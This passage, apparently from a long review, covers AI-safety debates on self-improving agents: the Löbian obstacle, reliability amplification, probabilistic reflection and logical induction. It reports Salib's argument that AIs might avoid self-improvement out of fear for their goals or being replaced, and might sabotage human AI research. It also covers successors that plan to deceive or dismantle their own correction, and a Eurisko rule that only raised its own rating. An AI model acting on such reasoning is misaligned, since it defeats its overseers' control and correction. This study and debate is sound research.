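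He and Steinhardt came back to this in a meeting transcribed in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014). Yudkowsky put humans at about 2 on a scale from 0 for a bacterium to 10 for a superintelligent machine. Steinhardt had just disputed that humans are not very self-modifying, but was willing to accept the 2 if the scale measured self-modification.

Muehlhauser gave two replies to the claim that humans modify themselves all the time and keep their goals. The first is that people's goals change fairly often. The second is that people hardly modify themselves at all, since even his loss of faith left his brain's learning algorithm as it was. These replies support different conclusions. If goals shift even while the learning algorithm stays fixed, human judgement seems bad at preserving goals. But if the algorithm has never changed, nobody has ever tried what Fallenstein's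 emulation tries, and human history has no examples of it succeeding or failing.

Fallenstein thought people's goals change little compared with how much a new brain architecture could change them. A committed environmentalist may come to find environmentalism misguided, but nobody becomes a committed "triangularist" who feels a moral duty to make every everyday tool triangular. Some traits, such as condemning murder, appear in every human culture, and she argued that a deep enough change to the architecture could make something as odd as triangularism equally universal.

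Muehlhauser also asked her about an imaginary John Doe, who feels sure he could modify himself many times without changing his goals, given enough computing power and time to think. She thought he underestimated the difficulty and was fairly likely to be wrong.

All of this removes a reason for optimism, because nobody has shown that careful human judgement can steer a long series of rewrites. But the lack of an example does not mean that such judgement would fail. To predict failure, Fallenstein also needs a reason to think that ordinary mistakes would do serious damage.

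### Mistakes that affect every later decision

A commenter in the 2013 discussion argued that errors in self-prediction matter more for an agent that rewrites itself than for a person. A person predicts what she would do in particular situations. Her life is made up of many such situations, so she can get the overall picture roughly right as long as she is right on average. An agent that rewrites itself must also predict how it would behave if it changed its way of making decisions, and a wrong prediction there affects every later situation.

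If the emulation wrongly predicts that it will enjoy a party, it has one dull evening. But suppose it approves a change meant to speed up its thinking that also makes it slightly less bothered by evidence against its own opinions. The changed emulation then judges the next proposal, and the one after that. It is a little worse at spotting bad changes, including more of the same kind, and a little less likely to notice that anything has gone wrong.

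Another participant replied that humans go on making good predictions after bad ones, and that an agent thrown into disarray by one wrong prediction would not last long anyway. The commenter answered that an agent that can rewrite its own decision-making is vulnerable in this way, so it needs much more reliable predictions just to keep working.

Yudkowsky made a similar argument to Steinhardt in the Open Philanthropy transcript, where he called each self-modification "a potentially critical failure". Steinhardt thought this underestimated how robust a mind can be, because the rest of a brain goes on working after a surgeon cuts out part of it, and hardly any decision comes from a single place. He did not believe that a well-built system would suggest ten thousand good policies and then one that ruins everything. Yudkowsky replied that brains tolerate the kinds of disturbance they met in the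 past, plus some others by luck, and that people cannot edit their own code.

Steinhardt's observation suggests that a designer could keep mistakes local by requiring several separate parts of the mind to agree before any change takes effect, so that one faulty part could not approve its own successors. This requirement would have stopped the change in the example if the other parts still took contrary evidence into account. But it protects the agent only as long as rewrites leave it in place, and an agent that redesigns itself thoroughly will eventually have to decide whether to change the requirement too.

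### Why the far future calls for proof

People usually become very confident in something by trying it many times. If someone drew a thousand items from a well-mixed barrel and found no bad ones, Yudkowsky would trust the next draw. Trying a policy ten thousand times in simulation and then once in reality is different, because the real case is not drawn from the same population as the simulated ones. He doubted that statistical testing could make anyone even 90 per cent confident in a superintelligence.

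One commenter on the Löbian obstacle had proposed that an agent could avoid proof altogether by simulating its candidate successors and looking for situations in which the old and new versions behave differently. This would not have satisfied Fallenstein, who argued to MIRI that an early rewrite must keep working as planned even when the AI is far more intelligent than any person and runs machinery on many planets. Nobody can simulate that without already having comparable resources. Steinhardt suggested a statistical tool, the martingale, that would allow somewhat larger risks at some steps, but Fallenstein pointed out that most steps would still need some source of extreme confidence.

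That leaves abstract reasoning about situations that nobody can observe or imitate, so Fallenstein turns to machine-checked proof. Proof can cover cases that sampling cannot. For example, a simple proof shows that the sum of any two even numbers is even, including numbers too long to write down.

Fallenstein's argument works by elimination, so it depends on her list of alternatives being complete. Christiano was open to justification from past experience. Fallenstein admitted that some quite different kind of reasoning might work, or something close to ordinary logic that escapes Löb's theorem, but she asked how anyone would find it. She did not expect ordinary AI research to arrive at a safe kind of reasoning by itself unless almost every kind apart from the human one is easy to make safe. She thought work that stays close to logic was a relatively promising way to search.

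She chose formal proof, which is the kind of reasoning that the Löbian obstacle affects. This is why she wanted to study the obstacle even though she agreed that people do not face it.

### What the AI would prove, and what it would estimate

No proof can guarantee what a physical computer will do, because a cosmic ray may strike a transistor and corrupt a calculation. Fallenstein therefore proposed that the AI prove theorems about how its program behaves on ideal hardware, or on hardware whose error rate stays below some bound. It would then use probability and error correction to argue that a real machine is extremely likely to behave the same way.

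The second step can add very little risk. Suppose three computers each have a one-in-a-million chance of getting a calculation wrong, and their errors are independent. If the system takes the majority answer, it goes wrong only when at least two of them fail, which happens about three times in a trillion.

Fallenstein expected the AI to use logic as one tool among several, to prove theorems about all of its own parts but not to reason about chairs. Those parts include ones that learn from data, although the theorems about them would be modest. For example, the AI might prove that an image-recognition routine always finishes within a certain number of steps, or that it works correctly under assumptions that have held in a very large number of cases. The routine could rely on tricks that work for reasons nobody fully understands, because the AI can recover from misreading an image, but the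 code that checks whether future rewrites keep the same goals could not.

Yudkowsky made nearly the same distinction when Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, asked him at the Open Philanthropy meeting whether a statistically trained vision module would by itself make an AI unsafe. Yudkowsky was basically happy to include one if people understood its learning algorithm and it only supplied beliefs. He wanted much more rigour for any component that directly controls policy or self-modification, because an error there can distort the system's future goals.

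This division makes the proposal more practical but narrows what the proofs establish. Fallenstein wanted certainty about statements such as "this AI design won't destroy the world", but she also said that no realistic AI would literally prove that its actions lead to good outcomes. These remarks are consistent if the theorem is about the program, for instance that every later version will rank plans by the same standard as the first. Whether that standard picks out good plans in a solar system full of machines depends on facts about the world, which the AI's proof would have to include as assumptions. Proof can protect a goal from corruption when the AI rewrites itself, but choosing the standard and the assumptions still requires difficult judgments about the distant future.

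### Whether an AI could verify all of itself

Muehlhauser was surprised that Fallenstein expected proofs about every component. Engineers apply formal verification only to small parts of safety-critical software, such as flight control. As he understood it, the methods scale badly because the computations become intractable and because people need many hours to write a correct specification, the formal statement of what a complicated system is supposed to do. He also noted that AI based on logic is generally far less capable than AI that learns from data.

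Fallenstein answered that future AIs should be smarter than people and should not tire of turning an idea into a long chain of dull intermediate steps. Engineers usually have a good intuitive idea of why their program works, she argued, but the brain stores that idea in a form very unlike a formal proof, and translating it takes most of the effort of verification. Someone who builds a mind from scratch could give it intuitions about code that convert easily into proofs. Such an AI might do much of its thinking about programs by working directly with representations of proofs, where a human would use words and pictures.

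This is a reasonable reply to the complaint about labour. It helps less with the specification, because someone still has to decide what the system should do, and a prover will verify a system against a mistaken specification as readily as against a correct one. The reply also helps least with the first AI in the series, which in Fallenstein's own picture is not much cleverer than its builders. Yet that AI's rewrites need as much care as any later ones, because everything afterwards inherits their errors.

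The explanation also depends on someone building the mind from scratch in a suitable form. Developers today instead train large neural networks, whose workings nobody designed piece by piece and which don't come with an intuitive account of why they work that anyone could translate into a proof. Muehlhauser's remark about capability remains a serious difficulty, because the architecture that would make Fallenstein's proofs easy is not the one that has produced the most capable systems.

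### AIs that might refuse to improve themselves

In Fallenstein's second ending, an agent stops if it can neither prove that a rewrite is safe nor trust its own judgement enough. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argued in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that most AIs capable of improving themselves would do the same. He applied the usual case for fearing advanced AI to an AI that is thinking of building a better one. He allowed readers to treat words such as "fear" and "want" as metaphors, because the argument requires only that the AI act as if it had such states.

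The usual argument that highly capable AI threatens people has three premises. A highly capable system can have almost any goal. Resources, power and its own survival are useful to it whatever its goal is. Giving it the goals one wants, which researchers call alignment, is hard. None of these premises depends on who builds the system, so a more capable successor threatens the AI that creates it much as it threatens people.

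Salib disputes the idea that an AI has an advantage here because it could copy its own goal into its successor. His argument starts with training, in which a formula called the objective function scores what the system does. The system may come to pursue something that only coincided with high scores. In one experiment he cites, an AI used keys to open chests and earned reward only for opening them. The training environment always had more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. When the researchers put the AI in an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys, though half were useless.

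Salib imagines an AI that learned to make paper clips by bending metal and now values bending for its own sake. It trains a successor on the same objective function, but the successor discovers that casting clips in moulds is more efficient and comes to value casting. The successor scores better on the objective function but is a disaster by the first AI's values. To prevent this, the first AI would have to find its real goals, which training has spread across billions of numerical parameters, and transfer them to the successor. Human researchers have not learned to do that either. This problem doesn't depend on Löb's theorem, so an AI that never proves anything could end up in the same position as Fallenstein's emulation.

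Salib thought that whether an AI would stop depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: seeing the danger, improving itself, and aligning what it builds. He thought seeing the danger was the easiest, because most people can follow the argument for AI risk but only a few can advance the state of the art in AI. He expected alignment to come last, because aligned systems are rare among capable ones. An AI that gained the abilities in this order would understand the risk of improving itself before it could do so, and would wait until it had solved alignment. If alignment instead came before any awareness of the danger, the AI would never pause. But alignment would then have to be so easy that it happens without anyone aiming for it, which would probably be good for people too.

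Salib predicted from this that progress would level off for a time once AIs reached roughly human ability, at least if the decision were up to the AIs. This condition makes the prediction hard to test, because people can keep improving AI regardless of what the AIs prefer.

Commenters on a shorter version that Salib posted on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, objected that many improvements create no successor to fear. An AI could buy better processors, learn more about the world, or train narrow systems to use as tools. One commenter imagined being an emulation and was comfortable with getting faster hardware, or even a calculator or search engine built into their brain. With the experience and intelligence gained that way, the emulation might then be able to prove that deeper changes are safe. This is a plausible path between Fallenstein's two endings, though it still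 leads to the proofs that she thought necessary.

Salib agreed that some improvements carry less risk, but thought they were less likely to transform what an AI can do and hard to identify with certainty. Even an increase in speed may be risky. Following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, he argued that an emulation running very fast would become very different from the person it copied, because it would face different costs and find a slow world difficult to deal with. He also doubted that an AI could protect itself by changing in small steps and restoring a backup if something went wrong, because an AI whose goals had changed would want to keep the new ones. An emulation could avoid this problem by leaving an unmodified copy in charge of the backups, as long as that copy could still understand and control the modified version.

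The other difficulty, which Salib acknowledged, is that an arms race could push AIs into improvements that none of them wants. He hoped they would cooperate better than people do, since they might show each other their code and there might be very few of them at first. They might also sabotage human research to stop anyone from building something more powerful. One commenter expected an AI under pressure to accept a limited risk instead. It could make copies of itself to work on alignment, forbid them to copy themselves, and delete them after a short time.

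Salib also observed that developers are likely to stop running old models once they have better ones. He offered this as a reason for AIs to obstruct human progress, but it is equally a reason for an AI to risk improving itself. If it declines and its developers replace it next year, its caution has not preserved its goals. Taking the risk may be the better choice if it has a fair chance of producing a successor that shares those goals.

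Caution also does little good unless it is widespread. Another forum commenter suggested that the first AIs to improve themselves repeatedly may be those that do not care about keeping their values. Fallenstein's emulation set out to save the world, and if it stops because it cannot be sure of itself, a less careful agent may carry on.

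## The view that sound judgement is enough without proof

Christiano thought that an agent in the emulation's position would need only good values and good judgement to decide whether to carry on, not a theory of self-trust. He argued this in *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, an essay on the website Arbital that changed Fallenstein's mind on several points.

### Approving a successor as an ordinary decision

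Christiano imagines an agent A that shares its designers' values, so it ranks outcomes as they would. A is also as good as they are at estimating both facts about the world and the results of unfinished calculations.

Now suppose A is considering building B. A can estimate how well things will go if B exists, just as it estimates other quantities, and if it estimates as well as people do, its answer will not be predictably too high or too low. If B works towards the same goals, A will recognise that B's existence tends to be good. A can therefore judge B's value correctly without assuming that whatever B proves is true. A cannot work out in advance everything that B will compute, but people face the same logical uncertainty whenever they rely on a calculation they have not checked.

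Suppose A thinks a design has a 90 per cent chance of working, for a gain of 10 units, and a 10 per cent chance of going wrong, for a loss of 200. The expected value is 9 − 20 = −11, so A rejects the design. If further work reduces the chance of failure to 1 per cent, the expected value becomes 9.9 − 2 = 7.9, and A builds it. Because A gives the loss as much weight as its designers do, it takes as much care as they would want.

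Christiano concluded that researchers would probably solve stable self-improvement on the way to human-level AI, and that if they did not, they could safely leave the problem to a human-level AI.

The argument fails if the agent lacks either property. An agent with excellent judgement but the wrong values will choose successors that serve those values. If its values are right but its calibration is poor, it might put the risk at 1 per cent when it is really 10 per cent, and build the design expecting to gain 7.9 when the true expected value is −11. The agent must also be calibrated about successors in particular, because one that has judged thousands of easy questions and only a few successors could have an excellent overall record and still be overconfident about what it builds.

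Comparing many designs makes this harder. If A estimates the value of fifty designs and builds the one with the highest estimate, it will tend to pick one it has overrated, even if its estimates are right on average. It can correct for this by lowering its estimate of the winner, but only if it knows how large its errors usually are.

Fallenstein's emulation has both of Christiano's properties almost by definition, since it has Steinhardt's values and judges as well as he does. Christiano's argument implies that if the emulation gave up, giving up would be the right decision, but not that it would get through its billion changes. If it did give up, less careful competitors would race ahead, and Christiano took this more seriously than the worry that the agent would be careless. But he thought a human-level AI would also be human-level at building reliable systems, so it could do the necessary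 research when the need arose. His intuition was that doing the research earlier would not help much.

### Self-trust from experience

According to Christiano, people have no built-in axiom that their own conclusions are true, and they trust themselves as far as experience has shown them to be reliable. He thought an agent should treat its own judgements much as it treats those of wise peers. If a colleague has nearly always been right about train times, her word is strong evidence that the train leaves at noon, until the station clerk says the timetable changed yesterday. The toy agent could not withdraw its trust in this way, because an agent that accepts "if T proves P, then P" must accept P once it has the proof, whatever else it learns.

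Christiano used a self-referential sentence to show how this kind of trust works in the face of the puzzles behind Gödel's and Löb's theorems. Let X be the sentence "I assign this sentence less than 50 per cent probability". Suppose Anna assigns X a probability of 49 per cent and then learns that she does. That fact makes X true, so she starts believing X. She had good reason to trust her earlier judgement, but her new information includes everything she could learn about X from that judgement, and more. Similarly, if Anna learns "I assign Y a probability of 49 per cent, and Y is true", she starts believing Y.

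But once Anna believes X, X is false, and if she notices this she has to change her mind again. A reasoner who had to settle on one probability for X, and know exactly what it was, would find no acceptable number, because anything below 50 per cent makes X true and anything from 50 per cent upwards makes it false. Christiano's example does not remove this difficulty, but it does show that a reasoner can learn about her own beliefs, and usually trust them, without having to keep them.

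He admitted that it is unclear how an agent learns that a source is trustworthy, or what that knowledge consists of. This matters when an agent rewrites itself, because an agent that bases trust only on experience needs some experience with its new successor before relying on it for anything important.

Another worry was that designers might leave out a pattern of reasoning that humans accept. The first AI would then regard the pattern as a mistake and build successors that reject it too. Christiano doubted this, because an agent that wants to predict well will adopt whatever patterns lead to correct predictions, including the laws of arithmetic. He took the history of logic as evidence that people had arrived at their own rules in a similar way.

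One commenter on the essay was not fully convinced. In standard logic, any list of axioms that a computer can check and that fits the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on also fits structures with extra "numbers" that counting never reaches. People seem to know which numbers they mean, but the commenter could not see how an AI that began with such axioms would learn which ones those are. The AI might accept set theory because it is useful, and use it to define the ordinary numbers. The commenter conceded that this was not a bad answer, but still feared that the AI might miss something in the human idea and dismiss it as irrational.

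### Why tens of rewrites might be enough

Christiano thought that talk of billions of changes was misleading. He argued that bugs are not catastrophic before AI does most of the work of designing AI, and that after that point a few changes make the agent so much better at design that it can replace its earlier work. Ten improvements of 30 per cent each, for example, multiply its efficiency by about 13.8. The original designers have to worry about only tens of important changes, because a much more capable agent will reconsider everything afterwards.

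Many individual edits will improve efficiency by far less than 30 per cent. At 0.1 per cent each, an agent would need about 2,600 edits to become 13.8 times as efficient. But it could combine them into ten packages of about 260 and test each package as a whole. Waiting sacrifices little speed. Just before a release, the agent works at 1/1.3, or 77 per cent, of the speed it would have reached by applying each edit immediately, and the rest of the time it loses less. Christiano did not think that a package of many small edits was almost bound to fail. Ordinary software releases also combine many small features, and failures in related changes tend to occur together.

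Another commenter thought 30 per cent was a large gain even for a major software change in machine learning. If the typical gain were 3 per cent, the same total would take about 89 changes, which is more than Christiano's "tens" suggests but far fewer than a billion.

Christiano worried most about a bug that would conceal itself. Such a bug would have to leave the program behaving almost exactly as intended while changing its goal, and he thought this kind much easier to avoid than bugs in general. He also thought an unforeseen situation was unlikely to disable several separate supervisory systems at once. The hardest bugs to guard against are those an attacker searches for, and he saw no attacker in ordinary AI design.

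The older version can also stay in place and watch the new one work. If the successor is only slightly more capable, its predecessor can still follow its arguments and judge its results. A successor that planned to deceive would have to calculate when deception was worthwhile, and the predecessor might catch it making that calculation.

These estimates fit hand-written programs better than trained ones. In Salib's paper-clip example, the successor acquires a different goal even though nobody has made a programming error. Christiano's argument that such bugs are rare barely addresses how often a successor's goal changes without one. With trained systems, much more therefore depends on whether the predecessor can read what the successor is thinking.

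### The difficulty of building the first agent

In *Trustworthy automated philosophy?*, Fallenstein (2014) accepted much of this argument and wrote that she had not considered it before. She agreed that the plan had a good chance of working if people could build a first agent that shared their values and reasoned as well as they did about computers and the outside world. She added the condition that the agent have a clean design that its human team understood.

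In Fallenstein's version, the agent makes ten or twenty improvements of about 30 per cent each, for a total gain of 13 to 190 times. Each version watches its successor, including while the successor builds and watches further versions. It looks for mistakes in reasoning and for thoughts of, say, deceiving its predecessor. If it finds any, it shuts the successor down and fixes the bug. Fallenstein was even willing to let a version approve a faulty successor, provided it could detect the fault before the successor did any harm. The design has to be clean because otherwise nobody could be confident that the monitors saw everything.

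She still did not think this reliable enough for an entire intelligence explosion. Instead, the improved agent would use its greater ability to invent a safer way of reasoning for the much longer and more radical series of changes that followed. This is a large concession from her 2013 position, because it accepts informal judgement for the first stage.

Fallenstein doubted that people could build the first agent in time and be justifiably confident in it. They would need to know that it was pursuing the goals they had given it, and that it would reason well about surprising problems it hadn't been tested on. She thought a clean design might settle the question of goals, since the builders could look at the part of memory that stores them. She was more worried about the untested problems. She reported that Yudkowsky worried more about the goals. He thought that an agent that could prove fifty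 interesting theorems to the satisfaction of top mathematicians would probably keep its original goals through an intelligence explosion, whether or not those were the goals people wanted.

Fallenstein replied that proving theorems leaves some kinds of reasoning untested. An agent might discover that the world does not contain the things its goals refer to, as someone who wants to save souls might conclude that there are no souls. It might also stop treating itself as separate from the world it acts on. She believed that these examples shifted Yudkowsky's view considerably. Christiano thought that an agent good at predicting the world, including the AIs it runs, would handle both cases.

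She also considered the objection that people face strange new problems too, and nobody demands more of them. Animals cope in cities and trees survive with holes in their trunks because natural selection is better than human engineers at making things robust. Human reasoning may owe its reliability in unfamiliar situations to natural selection too, in which case an artificial reasoner could match people on every test and still lack that reliability.

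Commenters on Christiano's essay objected that an agent might begin improving itself before it has human-level judgement. One described a machine that specialises in mathematics and computer science and improves itself faster than people can help it. Nick Bostrom had called this a "competence gap", in which the machine can improve itself but cannot weigh the risks as its designers would. Christiano agreed that abilities might develop unevenly, but he would have found it odd if an AI could understand why its successors would be effective but not, even with human help, why it was motivated to do the right things.

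Another commenter cited Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that modified its own rules of thumb. One of those rules did nothing except raise its own rating. Christiano was sceptical of claims about Eurisko, but the example illustrates the objection, because his argument assumes human-level judgement and does not rule out such mistakes in a much weaker system.

Fallenstein thought people could manage this early stage by keeping a small part of the system that only they could change. She pointed to Milawa, a theorem prover that starts with a simple proof checker. A user can replace the checker with a more powerful one by proving that the new checker accepts only theorems that the old one could also verify. The code that makes the replacement stays fixed, so nothing needs to be proved about it and the Löbian obstacle does not arise. She considered this arrangement suitable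 for a programmers' assistant but very problematic for an AI that acts in the world.

### Combining fallible judgements

If the first agent is not reliable enough, many copies of it together might be. Christiano later developed this idea as part of a plan to build capable systems by combining many weaker agents. But combining agents can also reduce reliability. In an example from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, an agent misbehaves 1 per cent of the time, so a task that needs ten of its decisions to be right fails 9.6 per cent of the time.

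Christiano's remedy, reliability amplification, is to have three copies discuss each decision. Each copy proposes an action and votes for every proposal it approves of. The system then picks at random among the proposals with the most votes. In the best case, two sound copies always outvote a faulty one, so the decision goes wrong only if at least two copies are faulty. If each copy fails independently 1 per cent of the time, this happens in about 0.03 per cent of decisions. Over ten decisions, the chance that at least one goes wrong falls from about 9.6 per cent with a single copy to about 0.3 per cent with three.

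The remedy works only if the copies are already fairly reliable. If each copy fails 5 per cent of the time, a vote reduces this to about 0.7 per cent, but ten such decisions in a row fail about 7 per cent of the time, which is worse than a single copy. If designers keep alternating between voting and chaining decisions, a system that starts with a 1 per cent failure rate becomes more reliable with each round, while one that starts at 5 per cent becomes less reliable.

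It matters even more that the copies fail independently. Suppose half of the 1 per cent failure rate comes from problems that mislead all three copies at once. Voting removes almost none of those failures, so there is about a 5 per cent chance that at least one of ten decisions fails. If a question independently misleads each copy 60 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong about 65 per cent of the time, which is worse than relying on a single copy. Christiano set such questions aside as a separate problem. In his model, a copy is either sound on every question or, with a small probability, hostile.

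Judgement is also harder to put to a vote than arithmetic, because correct calculators all give the same answer, while a question of judgement may have many good answers. Christiano imagined a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, from which each copy picks at random. If copies with good answers cannot recognise other good answers, discussion cannot reduce the failure rate below 1 per cent. A long plan is harder still, because the copies must share enough of their reasoning for the others to continue if one fails. The scheme also requires copies of roughly equal ability, since a much cleverer hostile member could probably persuade the other two to make a bad choice.

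### Departures that training may not remove

Yudkowsky doubted that combination or further training would make a system reliable enough. He expected a trained system to do mostly what its trainers wanted, with odd exceptions he called "squiggles". These are inputs that look normal but cause unintended behaviour, like the slightly altered pictures that make an image classifier mistake one object for another. He did not think realistic amounts of extra computing power would remove them. If he is right, voting among copies of one trained system will not help much, because an input that misleads one copy will probably mislead the rest.

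Christiano answered that the system does not have to match the intended behaviour exactly. Trainers can train it on the inputs where it fails, and repeat, as long as no single failure is beyond recovery. He agreed that the hard case is a failure in which the system dismantles the mechanism meant to correct it. He hoped to address this by training systems to stay well away from anything irreversible, which might be much easier than reproducing human judgement in every detail.

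In a 2018 critique that MIRI published with Christiano's replies, Yudkowsky also argued that trustworthy parts need not form a trustworthy whole. If many good people each carry out one small step of a program that none of them understands, their goodness has no effect on what the program does. Christiano agreed, but argued that dangerous behaviour comes from particular pressures in how a system searches for results. He hoped to combine agents without adding such pressures, and wanted to test this by experiment.

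The two also discussed building the parts by training an AI to imitate people. A perfect imitation of a good person would be as safe as that person. Yudkowsky asked how quickly safety is lost as the imitation gets worse. He was not worried by a copy of Christiano that was only slightly less intelligent, but a copy that merely seemed human to human judges could have any flaw they cannot detect. His example was a program that solves a Rubik's cube and secretly uses the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. It is much easier to check that such a program solves the cube than to check that it does nothing else.

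Christiano neither expected nor relied on perfect imitation. He wanted a more capable overseer to inspect the weaker agent's reasoning for hidden side effects, and he wanted ways to find the situations in which an agent would fail badly. He considered both problems hard, and said he would be largely convinced that his own approach was doomed if Yudkowsky showed that either was impossible. By then, the case for judgement without proof had come to depend on methods for inspecting and testing judgement that did not yet exist.

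### What remained of the case for studying the obstacle

Christiano's essay is compatible with his 2013 defence of research on the Löbian obstacle. He still calls reasoning about oneself a possibly productive test case for understanding logical uncertainty, and denies only that the safety of self-improving AI depends on solving the problem in advance. A commenter under *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* had already accepted that the eventual builders of safe AI might solve it as a side effect of other work, but thought that researchers would learn more about stable self-modification by working on it.

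But Christiano's priorities changed. According to the essay, methods for licensing successors hold little promise unless they also improve an agent's predictions. By 2018, he was telling Yudkowsky that research on tiling agents looked to him like procrastination on the key difficulties, although he expected it to help a little.

MIRI had moved closer to Christiano on the underlying question. When Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews of MIRI's papers, one reviewer sided with Christiano and thought the obstacle was probably no problem for agents that reason with probabilities and judge their own reliability from the kind of evidence people use. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) agreed with most of this and noted that people more or less trust themselves most of the time. He thought the real disagreement was over how hard it is to align an AI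 smarter than people without a principled understanding of how it reasons. Practical systems will use rules of thumb, but Soares expected those rules to fail if they approximate an ideal that fails when applied to itself. He therefore wanted to find a form of probabilistic reasoning that provably works when applied to itself.

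## Formal candidates for reasoning between human judgement and proof

The kind of reasoning Soares wanted had come up three years earlier. Fallenstein asked Steinhardt whether he was hoping for something similar to human reasoning but safer, and he essentially agreed. She found it easier to imagine something unlike both human and logical reasoning, or something very close to ordinary logic, but somebody would still have to find it.

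Steinhardt, who was working on logical uncertainty himself, thought researchers should know the existing literature or have experience with concrete cases, preferably both, before starting on such problems. Fallenstein conceded that MIRI's researchers had stumbled at a workshop that July because they did not know Haim Gaifman's earlier work on logical uncertainty well enough, and she called this an avoidable failure.

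Human judgement and proof fail in different places, and their failures suggest four tests for anything in between:

- It endorses successors without predicting their particular actions.
- It loses no strength from one generation to the next.
- Its errors are rare enough for the whole series of rewrites.
- A computer can carry it out.

In Fallenstein's view, human judgement is too error-prone but meets the other requirements. Agents that reason by proof and hand over to weaker successors make no errors if their axioms are true, but they lose strength with each handover.

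### Probabilities that describe themselves

The first candidate, which came out of a MIRI workshop, replaces truth with probability. In the 1930s, the logician Alfred Tarski showed that a consistent formal language of reasonable strength cannot define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it would contain a version of the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true", which is true exactly if it is not. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced that Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász had found a "loophole" in this theorem, which they present in their paper *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*.

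Every sentence φ receives a probability P(φ). The probabilities have to be coherent, which means that theorems get 1, contradictions get 0, and the probability of φ is the sum of the probabilities of "φ and ψ" and "φ and not ψ". The language also contains a symbol for P, so that sentences can be about the probabilities themselves. The reflection principle connects the two. For all fractions a and b,

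if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

If the system gives φ a probability of 0.7, it is therefore certain that this probability lies within any interval around 0.7, however narrow, such as 0.69999 to 0.70001. But the principle does not make the system certain that the probability is exactly 0.7.

This small gap avoids the liar paradox. Let X be the sentence "P(X) is less than 0.5", which Christiano later used to explain self-trust. Under the reflection principle, a value below 0.5 would make the system certain that X is true, and a value above 0.5 would make it certain that X is false. Both contradict the starting value, so P(X) must be 0.5. The system can then place P(X) within any margin of 0.5, but every such interval includes numbers on both sides, so it can't determine whether X is true. If the principle used closed intervals, with ≤ in place of <, a and b could both be 0.5.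 The system would then be certain that P(X) is exactly 0.5, and therefore that X is false, which contradicts P(X) being 0.5.

The existence proof uses a fixed-point theorem. It maps each assignment P to the collection of all coherent assignments that give probability 1 to the facts about P that the reflection principle requires. The theorem guarantees that some assignment belongs to its own collection, and any such assignment satisfies the principle. Fixed-point theorems often prove that something exists without giving a way to find it. For example, if someone crumples a sheet of paper and lays it on an identical flat sheet, the theorem guarantees that some point lies directly above its counterpart, but it gives no way to locate that point.

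In this case no algorithm can approximate a coherent P even to within 0.1, for a reason unconnected with reflection. Such an algorithm could separate all the provable sentences of arithmetic from all the refutable ones by checking whether each probability was close to 1 or close to 0, and logicians have proved that no program that always gives an answer can do this. The forum post *Is logic epistemically appropriate?* adds that any computable distribution puts all its probability on sets of beliefs that each contain a contradiction, because the reasoner cannot recognise all the consequences of its beliefs.

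Probabilistic reflection avoids the loss of strength because a single probability assignment can describe itself without a stronger system above it. However, it is not computable. It also covers beliefs rather than actions, and when researchers used it to let agents rely on their successors, they found a new kind of error.

### The button that nobody presses

Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button once, on any day. Each day's agent can press it or leave the job to its successor. Today's agent reasons that tomorrow's agent will either press the button or have good reason to believe that a later one will. It trusts its successor's conclusions, so it concludes that someone will press the button and does nothing. Every later agent reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button, although each is sure that a later one will.

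MIRI's researchers called this the procrastination paradox. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* works through it for agents that consult a reflective oracle, an idealised device derived from Christiano's logic that answers questions about programs able to consult it. Each agent presses the button unless it is certain that a later agent will. If any agent were less than certain, it would press, and that would make the outcome certain. So the only consistent state is one in which every agent is certain, yet nothing in that state requires any of them to press the button. According to the post, Christiano's own logic fails in a similar way.

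Agents that reason by proof have the same difficulty. The descending agents run out of levels, which an endless series of theories, each proving the next one sound, would avoid. A write-up from a December 2013 workshop at MIRI gives a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong about such series. If every theory in the series extends Peano arithmetic, all of them have only nonstandard models, meaning that they fit only structures with extra "numbers" that counting never reaches. None of the theories is true of the ordinary numbers, so none is sound. Such a theory can prove that someone presses the button on some day, even though that day never arrives. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* reports the same defect in Christiano's framework, where every coherent probability assignment that satisfies the reflection principle puts its probability only on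 nonstandard models.

One commenter found the paradox hard to take seriously, because so many ways of reasoning fail on infinite problems and such problems seem unlikely to come up. A deadline does remove the paradox. If an agent has to press the button within 100 days, the hundredth agent cannot pass the job on, and the earlier agents can rely on that. But a deadline also removes the need for an endless series of theories, since a hundred levels of the old hierarchy would be enough. The objection is therefore fair for any project with a known last step, but a series of self-improving AIs might not have one, and each AI could leave a difficult safety check to a more capable successor.

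### Beliefs as market prices

Computing a usable set of probabilities requires giving up coherence at any particular moment. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that starts with poor probability estimates for mathematical statements and improves them as it computes.

The idea comes from a stock market. Each sentence has a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for a sentence on a given day is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. A separate process proves theorems, which gradually settles which shares pay. Traders are strategies for buying and selling based on the prices, and each must be computable in polynomial time, roughly the time an efficient program takes. A market is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only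 a limited amount.

This condition forces the prices to become sensible. Suppose the reasoner kept pricing "this digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents for digits it had not yet calculated. A trader could sell those shares day after day, pay out on about one in ten, and grow rich. The reasoner therefore has to move its price to about 10 cents, long before it can calculate the digits. Garrabrant and colleagues showed that an inductor also learns accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs without the usual paradoxes. For a liar sentence about its own price, such as "today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents", the price settles towards 50 cents, much as P(X) had to be 0.5 in Christiano's framework.

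A shorter account, by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, lists strong trust in their own reasoning among the properties of inductors. The self-trust theorem makes this precise. Let φₙ be the sentence under consideration on day n, and let Lₙ be the price that the same inductor will give φₙ on some chosen later day. Let pₙ be a threshold such as 0.8. Then

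Eₙ[φₙ × H(Lₙ > pₙ)] ≳ pₙ × Eₙ[H(Lₙ > pₙ)].

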